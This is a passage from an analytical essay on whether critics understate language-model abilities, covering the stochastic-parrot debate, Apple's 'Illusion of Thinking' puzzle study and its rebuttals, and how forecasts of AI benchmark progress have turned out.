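A more charitable reading is that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, without aiming at the truth. This is compatible with any level of accuracy, and the rest of the lecture suggests that Bender had something like it in mind. She argues in her slides that a chatbot that is right 95% of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right half the time, presumably because someone who gets 50 wrong answers in 100 soon learns to verify everything, while someone who gets five may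 stop checking and act on all five. She adds that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, since people would no longer refine their questions or see how sources relate to each other.

Even the charitable reading leaves out the effect of training. Bender says in the same slides that developers design these systems to produce text "likely to get high scores from human raters". Raters prefer correct answers, at least when they can tell the difference, and if developers reward correct answers, the systems don't produce them just by accident.

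The comparison with the toy therefore underclaims. It also adds nothing to the lecture's better arguments, which would hold even if a chatbot were always right. A student who used a chatbot that evening and found most of its answers correct would have had reason to doubt the rest of the lecture.

### Whether models only predict the next word

In newspapers, the argument about meaning usually becomes the claim that a language model merely predicts the next word. The journalist Kelsey Piper attacked this claim in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in 2026. She was responding to Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for claims about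 climate change that are rarely outright false but still leave well-educated readers misinformed.

Piper begins by explaining how companies build chatbots. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. When she asked a base version of GPT-2 "who was the president in 1880", it continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", as if the question were the start of a sentence in a history book. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated that as more text to continue and made up a letter by a Mrs Taylor.

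Developers next use instruction tuning, training the model on examples of instructions followed by suitable responses until it responds to an instruction instead of continuing it. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces whole answers, the developers score them, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Answers score higher if they are accurate and satisfy the user, though sometimes a refusal scores higher. Piper suggests that a fairer short description would be a machine that interprets text and finds the response its creators would most approve of.

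One reader replied beneath the article that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors". The reader argued that tuning only shifts the probabilities and that nearly all of the information in a chatbot was already in the base model.

The reader correctly describes how the text is produced. A tuned model still takes the text so far, gives each possible next token a probability, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. But tuning changes what the probabilities represent. In a base model, they estimate how existing text continues, so "and" may get a high probability after Piper's question because many sentences continue that way. After tuning, the name Rutherford B. Hayes becomes more likely because answers that begin with it earned higher scores. The model is then no longer predicting existing text, so "prediction" only loosely describes what it does.

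The fact that a model produces text one token at a time is also weak evidence of how much work goes into each token. To predict what follows "37 × 48 =", a model needs some way of arriving at 1,776. It might have memorised the answer or calculate it, and in both cases it would be predicting the next token.

Piper overstates her case in other places. She credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to the training that follows pretraining. But she compares a small model from 2019, which she admits is very weak, with a much larger and newer one, so her evidence can't separate the effects of tuning and size. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers before anyone tuned it to follow instructions, which suggests that part of what tuning does is make existing abilities easier to use. She also points out that a chatbot will produce very unlikely text on request, and asks how a mere predictor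 of likely text could do so. A defender of the phrase can easily answer that such text becomes likely once someone has asked for it.

Her stronger evidence is what the systems do. While she was writing, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found a base model that her laptop could run and installed it within five minutes. In another window, it was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, Claude Code found a screenshot of the error message on her computer, worked out the cause and fixed the code so that the game ran. These are one user's anecdotes, and the reader who defended the phrase had less success. Claude's code for that reader's larger project contained bugs, and finding them took nearly as much time as Claude had saved.

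Piper also offers a little evidence on whether underclaiming makes researchers less credible. She has watched a system do difficult work and now sees "no reasons" ever to hear the words "stochastic parrot" again. In her experience, programmers and analysts take AI seriously because they have seen it do things they knew to be hard. These reactions resemble that of the firm in Bowman's argument, which stops listening to a researcher after seeing the model work. But Piper rejects a phrase, and nothing in her article suggests that she would ignore a warning about bias from the people who coined it. She also says that readers who oppose AI need to understand it to oppose it well.

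### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model before it produces a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports experiments in which Anthropic researchers traced patterns of activity in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, then altered them to see whether the output changed. In one experiment, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So although the model was producing one token at a time, it had a last word ready before it began the line.

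In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Patterns associated with Texas became active, although the question didn't mention Texas, and the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those patterns with ones for California, it answered Sacramento.

It is hard to call this haphazard stitching. The second experiment also counts against the claim that the text reflects no model of the world, if a stored and usable relation between cities, states and capitals is a small part of such a model. It doesn't challenge Bender and Koller's definition, because the model may have learned everything it has about Texas from text, as Bowman's imaginary translation program did. The evidence is limited, because the researchers work for the company that sells the model and say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter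 of the prompts they tried.

### What an official could do with the claim

Suppose that in 2021 an education ministry wanted to know whether students would soon hand in essays written by a language model, and an adviser said that such models cannot, in principle, understand language. If the adviser was using Bender and Koller's definition, the claim doesn't answer the ministry's question and shouldn't reassure it. A model could write a passing essay without any access to meaning, just as the octopus could keep A company.

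The adviser might instead mean that the models will fail at any task that seems to require understanding. That would be reassuring, and examiners could have checked it by having a current model write some essays and marking them blind. Claims this definite have done badly so far. Pure language models learned to add small numbers, and chatbots are right far more often than chance would predict. Bender and Koller's more cautious prediction, that the octopus will eventually be exposed, has survived mainly because it specifies no test or date. If a model passes one test, a defender can always say that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

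Bender, Gebru and colleagues had given the ministry the warning it needed when they wrote that year that people would use language models to produce term papers. They based this prediction on the fluent text that GPT-3 could already write, not on their argument about meaning. Remembering only the term-paper example would have prepared an official better than remembering only the argument.

Some policy questions, though, don't depend on how well a model performs. If a city sets up a chatbot to explain its regulations, as New York has done, a shopkeeper who is told something false will want to know who is responsible. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* stresses that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for whether it is true. A model that has no intentions can't vouch for what it produces, so some person or organisation has to answer for it. This holds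 even if the chatbot is nearly always right, and an official can act on this point without predicting what the next model will do.

### Reading a mind into the text

The critics' most durable point is that people who understand a language can't help interpreting it, and they do so by imagining someone who meant something by the words. Bender and Koller recall that people grew attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, even though they knew it was a program. In the octopus story, A accepts the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!", because she supplies all the meaning herself.

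Fluency can hide serious errors for the same reason. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's translation program turned his Arabic post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police might have doubted a garbled translation, but this one read like something a person could have written, so they attributed it to him.

So an impression of understanding, formed while chatting with a model, is poor evidence of what it can do. Some of Piper's claims are open to this objection. She writes that, for almost any task on a computer, people will predict Claude best by expecting what a very smart and motivated human would do. Another reader, who shared her frustration with the parrot comparison, found this exaggerated. The reader called Claude Code "shockingly good" but said that it couldn't really operate software through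 windows and menus, and doubted that Piper would give it a credit card to book her flights. Her video game is better evidence, because whether it runs doesn't depend on what the player believes about the program that repaired it.

The habit can also mislead sceptics. GPT-3 treated the drink in Marcus and Davis's juice story as fatal, but the mistake disappeared when they reworded the question. A person who believed the drink was fatal would be badly confused about food, and nobody would trust their judgement on anything similar. Rewording the question would not have corrected that person's mistake. A single absurd answer was therefore weaker evidence about GPT-3's abilities than it would have been about a person's, though it is natural to judge both the same way.

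## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the puzzles models failed

Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 on a handful of stories. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested much newer reasoning models on puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before answering. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero beyond a certain size.

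The blogger thezvi, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes a post with 12 million views announcing that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". Critics soon replied that the models failed because of how the researchers ran the test. Some of their objections were right, and Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, but the main result held.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

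In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and it can never sit on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

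Checker Jumping starts with n red counters on one side of a gap and n blue counters on the other. The player swaps the colours by sliding counters forward or jumping them over a counter of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

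Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because models may have seen the answers to standard mathematics tests during training. They noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, although people did better in 2025.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, without tools. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

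On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest. Claude's thinking version solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, reads the paper's charts as showing that it succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven disks and almost never with eight. Models failed much sooner on the other puzzles, at four counters a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

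The reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

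### Whether the answers were too long

The best-known reply was Alex Lawsen's comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June 2025. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that large towers need more moves than a model can write in one answer. The table uses his estimate of about 10 tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect list of moves if each move independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong.

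| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A list for 13 disks doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt required models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution. A model that drafted the list and then repeated it as its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than 12 disks.

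But models were already failing at eight disks, where the list takes up about 4% of the token limit. In his first version, Lawsen explained this by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step, which would exhaust the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and he withdrew the assumption. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a repeat of the test with up to eight disks, in which no answer ran out of tokens.

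Lawsen then suggested that models stop early without being forced to. In one replication he cites, a model stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. A model that cuts its answer short leaves the list of moves unfinished, but every move it lists can still be correct.

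Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each puzzle size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often cycling through legal moves without making progress.

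### Small mistakes in a long list

Accuracy can fall steeply even if a model hasn't stopped reasoning. As the table shows, a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would solve most eight-disk puzzles and hardly any with 12 disks, even though its error rate per move is the same for both. Lawsen made the same point about errors in individual tokens.

Yet a constant error rate per move doesn't fit Claude's results very well. If half of its attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 50, then at the same error rate it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about 65% of the time. It did so nearly every time. In one case it also failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. Individual moves seem to become harder for the model on larger towers, though not by a consistent amount.

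Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in choosing tokens. It then failed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. So occasional unlucky token choices aren't the main cause of the failures.

### Crossings with no solution

Lawsen's strongest objection is that Shojaee and colleagues tested River Crossing at sizes that have no solution. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. A model that recognised this received the same zero as one that broke the rules.

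They removed these sizes from the revised paper. Their reply to critics explains that the puzzle changes considerably with six or more pairs, because it then needs a boat that holds four. They don't plainly admit that they had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles, but they correctly point out that most failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle simple despite the number of pairs. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back for the next, which moves everyone in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer routes work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, which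 Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. At least some of their River Crossing findings therefore applied to the models they tested but not to reasoning models in general.

Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding a valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

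### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable accuracy figure.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is well known and probably in the training data, so a model that produces it need not understand the puzzle. They compare the model to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Marcus makes the same comparison in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He adds that if models need programs to solve these puzzles, this supports his long-held view that AI should combine neural networks with explicit rules and code.

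The reply is partly fair, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps by itself could write complex code. In Lawsen's trial, models wrote a correct program for a tower whose moves they couldn't have listed, which answers the question for this puzzle. A human programmer would probably also make a mistake while listing all 32,767 moves.

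Shojaee and colleagues' experiment with a supplied procedure is better evidence, because it separates knowing what to do from doing it. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a complete method, and models still failed at roughly the same puzzle size as without it. For Checker Jumping, the prompt told the model to try each possible move and go back when it reached a dead end. The model still had to search for the solution, so the researchers overstate this result when they write that the model only had to execute given steps.

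A model fails the test if it can't write out all 1,023 moves in one answer, without tools or mistakes. It may still be able to solve the puzzle by writing and running a program, which is enough for someone who just wants the moves for ten disks. The restricted test matters more for tasks that no program can do, such as applying a long set of rules to an insurance claim and interpreting the wording at every step. Marcus is right that a system which loses its place in such a procedure is unreliable, even if it can explain the rules perfectly.

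Marcus also acknowledges that many people get Tower of Hanoi wrong with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do better than this, and that artificial general intelligence should too. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but it doesn't help show that models can't reason, since we don't conclude that a person can't reason because they lose track at move 50. Iman Mirzadeh, who led the study with Shojaee, told him that the argument rested instead on the steps the models took, which Mirzadeh called "not logical and intelligent".

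### Newer models on the same puzzles

Researchers have since solved far larger versions of Tower of Hanoi by dividing up the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that prompts a model for one move at a time. The model alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The system collects several answers for each move and chooses among them by vote. It solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

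*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a follow-up from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, reports that the same approach works less well on Checker Jumping. The researchers gave the models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models handled most moves easily, but at a few positions on the largest boards they chose the wrong move more than half the time. Adding votes can't fix that, because most of the votes at those positions are wrong. Different models failed at different positions, so no single position was too hard for all of them.

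Pushkin and Abbé asked for eight moves ahead whenever the answers disagreed, and combined the results. With this help, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, succeeded in every run with 16 counters a side and in 80% of runs with 17, which takes 323 moves. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed at 24 moves. The comparison is imperfect because those models got no such help and had to write the whole solution in one answer. But it suggests that the earlier collapse was a problem of execution that better methods can greatly reduce.

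Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on Blocks World planning problems with dozens of blocks, according to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), which cites similar findings for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

Models still fail on larger puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy was high on easy versions but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, past a size that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

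Their interpretation is weaker than their measurements. They expect accuracy to fall gradually if a model really reasons and abruptly if it matches patterns. But they also note that a model with a fixed chance of getting each move right will collapse sharply on Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with each disk. They define the collapse point as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gradual decline has such a point. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, so the limits may already have changed.

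### The paper and its headlines

The experiment supports the specific claim that reasoning models from early 2025, working without tools, couldn't reliably write out a solution to Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, even when they had the method and plenty of space. Some also failed on much shorter puzzles of other kinds. Anyone planning to have such a model follow a long procedure by itself had good reason to test it at full length first. As Marcus warns, success with six disks can create an "illusion of mastery".

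The Australian Computer Society's news site (ACS) stays close to this claim with its headline "Puzzles break advanced AI models". The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) refers to complex problems instead of puzzles, and Live Science's *AI reasoning models aren't as smart* reports a "total collapse when tasks get too complex". A reader would take these two to cover any difficult work. Yet Tower of Hanoi with ten disks is long rather than difficult, since the same simple rule produces every move. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recalls that reasoning models soon afterwards won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are difficult even for people who have trained for years.

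The viral post was wrong, because the paper reports that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles. Marcus was more careful in his newspaper article, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. He wrote that the paper had "all but" eviscerated the notion that these models can reason "reliably", and the word "reliably" makes the claim defensible for long procedures. He went further in his newsletter, arguing from the puzzles that the models had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence. But he also expected them to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing.

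The paper underclaimed in part. Counting impossible crossings as failures made the models look worse than they were, and the researchers corrected this only after others had pointed it out. The title also implies that the models' reasoning is an illusion, which a test of long, exact solutions can't establish. The programmer Simon Willison thought the title explained much of the attention the paper received, because it appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. The abstract on Apple's web page for the paper mentions "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the revised paper omits "crucial" and "true".

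Most of the measurements are not examples of underclaiming. The models were only a few months old, the paper named them, and the failures at eight disks held up when others repeated the test. Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* calls Lawsen's comment, the critics' favourite rebuttal, an "error-ridden joke", and Lawsen's first calculation was mistaken. But his objection to the impossible crossings was correct, and anyone who dismissed the whole comment because of the first mistake would have missed the clearest error in Apple's paper.

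## How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Shojaee and colleagues suspected that reasoning models were running into fundamental barriers, which is partly a prediction about later models. Since 2021, forecasters have made many predictions about AI that are more precise, and enough of them can now be checked to tell whether experts tend to underestimate progress.

A forecast can be too low without underclaiming what current models can do. In August 2021, the best language model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from school mathematics competitions. Forecasters that month expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. They badly underestimated progress, but they hadn't misdescribed the models of 2021. A researcher who repeated the 6.9% figure in July 2022 as a fact about current models would have been underclaiming.

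Low forecasts still matter to the objection. If experts systematically underestimate progress, officials who follow their advice will prepare too late, even if nobody misdescribes a model. That worry is weaker if experts err in both directions, because officials might then just as easily prepare for something that doesn't arrive.

### Steinhardt's contest

The MATH forecast came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned from the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table gives their August 2021 forecasts for 30 June 2022.

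| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges they thought 90% likely to contain the result, and the MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside them. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

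Luck partly explains the size of the MATH error. Google's Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The prizes were also small, about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

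Some forecasts were more accurate in the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared these scores with his own forecasts from July 2022, which had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The public forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. In the summer of 2022 their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems could already have achieved 74.2%.

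Steinhardt had thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were even more pessimistic than the contestants. But experts who wrote down numbers, with a little money at stake, did fairly well. He suggests that the effort of making a formal forecast helps, and that experts who volunteer one may be better informed to begin with. In either case, researchers' casual remarks at conferences are a poor guide to the probabilities they would give if asked.

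### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events of all kinds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

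| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in 12, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove the experts wrong. The four results together are stronger evidence against the forecasts, but they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would have given low probabilities to all four. If the questions had been independent, the experts' figures would have given this combination a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

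The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended existing trends.

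Both groups expected too little of AI, but the experts underestimated it less than the superforecasters, who were talented outsiders. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes a higher probability. This counts against blaming low expectations on experts who play AI down. The results don't vindicate people with alarming views either, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

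### The expert panel and time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the surveys as intended partly for policymakers who want something more precise than the competing stories about AI. Late in 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

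A reader's comment on that article makes the miss look smaller. The section contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two that no model had solved before. Luck also matters with so few problems, since a model able to solve 20% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was too low, but five solved problems are weak evidence that experts were four years behind.

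The panel has also forecast time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks and records which ones a model completes. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

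p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 0.8. A three-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for three hours, and it may finish such a task in minutes.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so small differences in the doubling time compound. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had put the doubling time at 5.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5, because METR had revised its measurements and new models had kept up the faster pace. Over three years, a doubling time of 5.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 93, and one of 4 months multiplies it by 512.

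When the panel's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) points out that more than seven months of the year remained. Most of the growth the experts expected by December had come in under three weeks, though this didn't yet prove them wrong.

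Their longer forecast looks more doubtful. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes fewer than two and a half doublings, or about 11 months at Lifland's rate. The experts must have expected growth to slow sharply, which could still happen. Even close observers have underestimated the pace. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon for all of 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March.

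### Failures that expired

Marcus and Davis's 2020 list of GPT-3's mistakes is a different kind of record because it accurately described an existing system. Besides the fatal juice, GPT-3's completions included sawing a door in half to get a table through it and a lawyer wearing a bathing suit to court. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that later models handled similar prompts much better, and took this as a sign that larger models would overcome the remaining failures. Marcus replied that fixing known examples does not fix the underlying weakness.

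Marcus is right that old prompts make a poor retest, since the next model may have seen the answers to famous ones in its training data. New stories of the same kind, written after the model's training, would be a fairer test. But his reply also replaces a list that anyone can check with a weakness that might appear in any untried example. To keep the claim testable, he would need to say how often a current model should fail on new examples. The Apple puzzles show that critics could still find new failures in 2025. By then, the clearest failures came from asking models to write out hundreds of moves without a mistake, whereas in 2020 a sentence or two about juice had been enough.

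In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that this "was probably true at the time" but that the models were now close.

Metaculus's contests between professional forecasters and AI programs support both of his claims. The programs are scored against the professionals, and zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the best programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, a clear win for the professionals. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, too close to call.

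De Neufville had also explained the old result by suggesting that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, since they didn't seem good at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge. He dropped this explanation once models began to solve important open problems in mathematics. His measurement was sound when he made it, but he was wrong to suspect that it reflected a lasting limit. Some superforecasters remain unimpressed. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, several argue that the benchmark's design makes an early AI win likely for reasons that have little to do with skill.

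### Forecasts that expected too much

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, a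 little above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on choices the graders made. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was slightly ahead of a typical run of the graders' own forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

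By November the same group had reversed direction. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, this was five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

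That doesn't cancel the earlier misses, since a wide estimate for one company doesn't replace 15 separate predictions. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such systems in 2027 below one half and worries that some people are overreacting. But the estimate for the company surprised people who study the question closely. In an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

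Other people have expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. Forecasters on Metaculus have also at times moved their dates for general AI later. These revisions are weaker evidence than a missed forecast, because nobody yet knows which date was right, but they show that the forecasters came to think their earlier dates were too soon.

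### A survey with errors both ways

The best evidence that forecasts err in both directions comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress for 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

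| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
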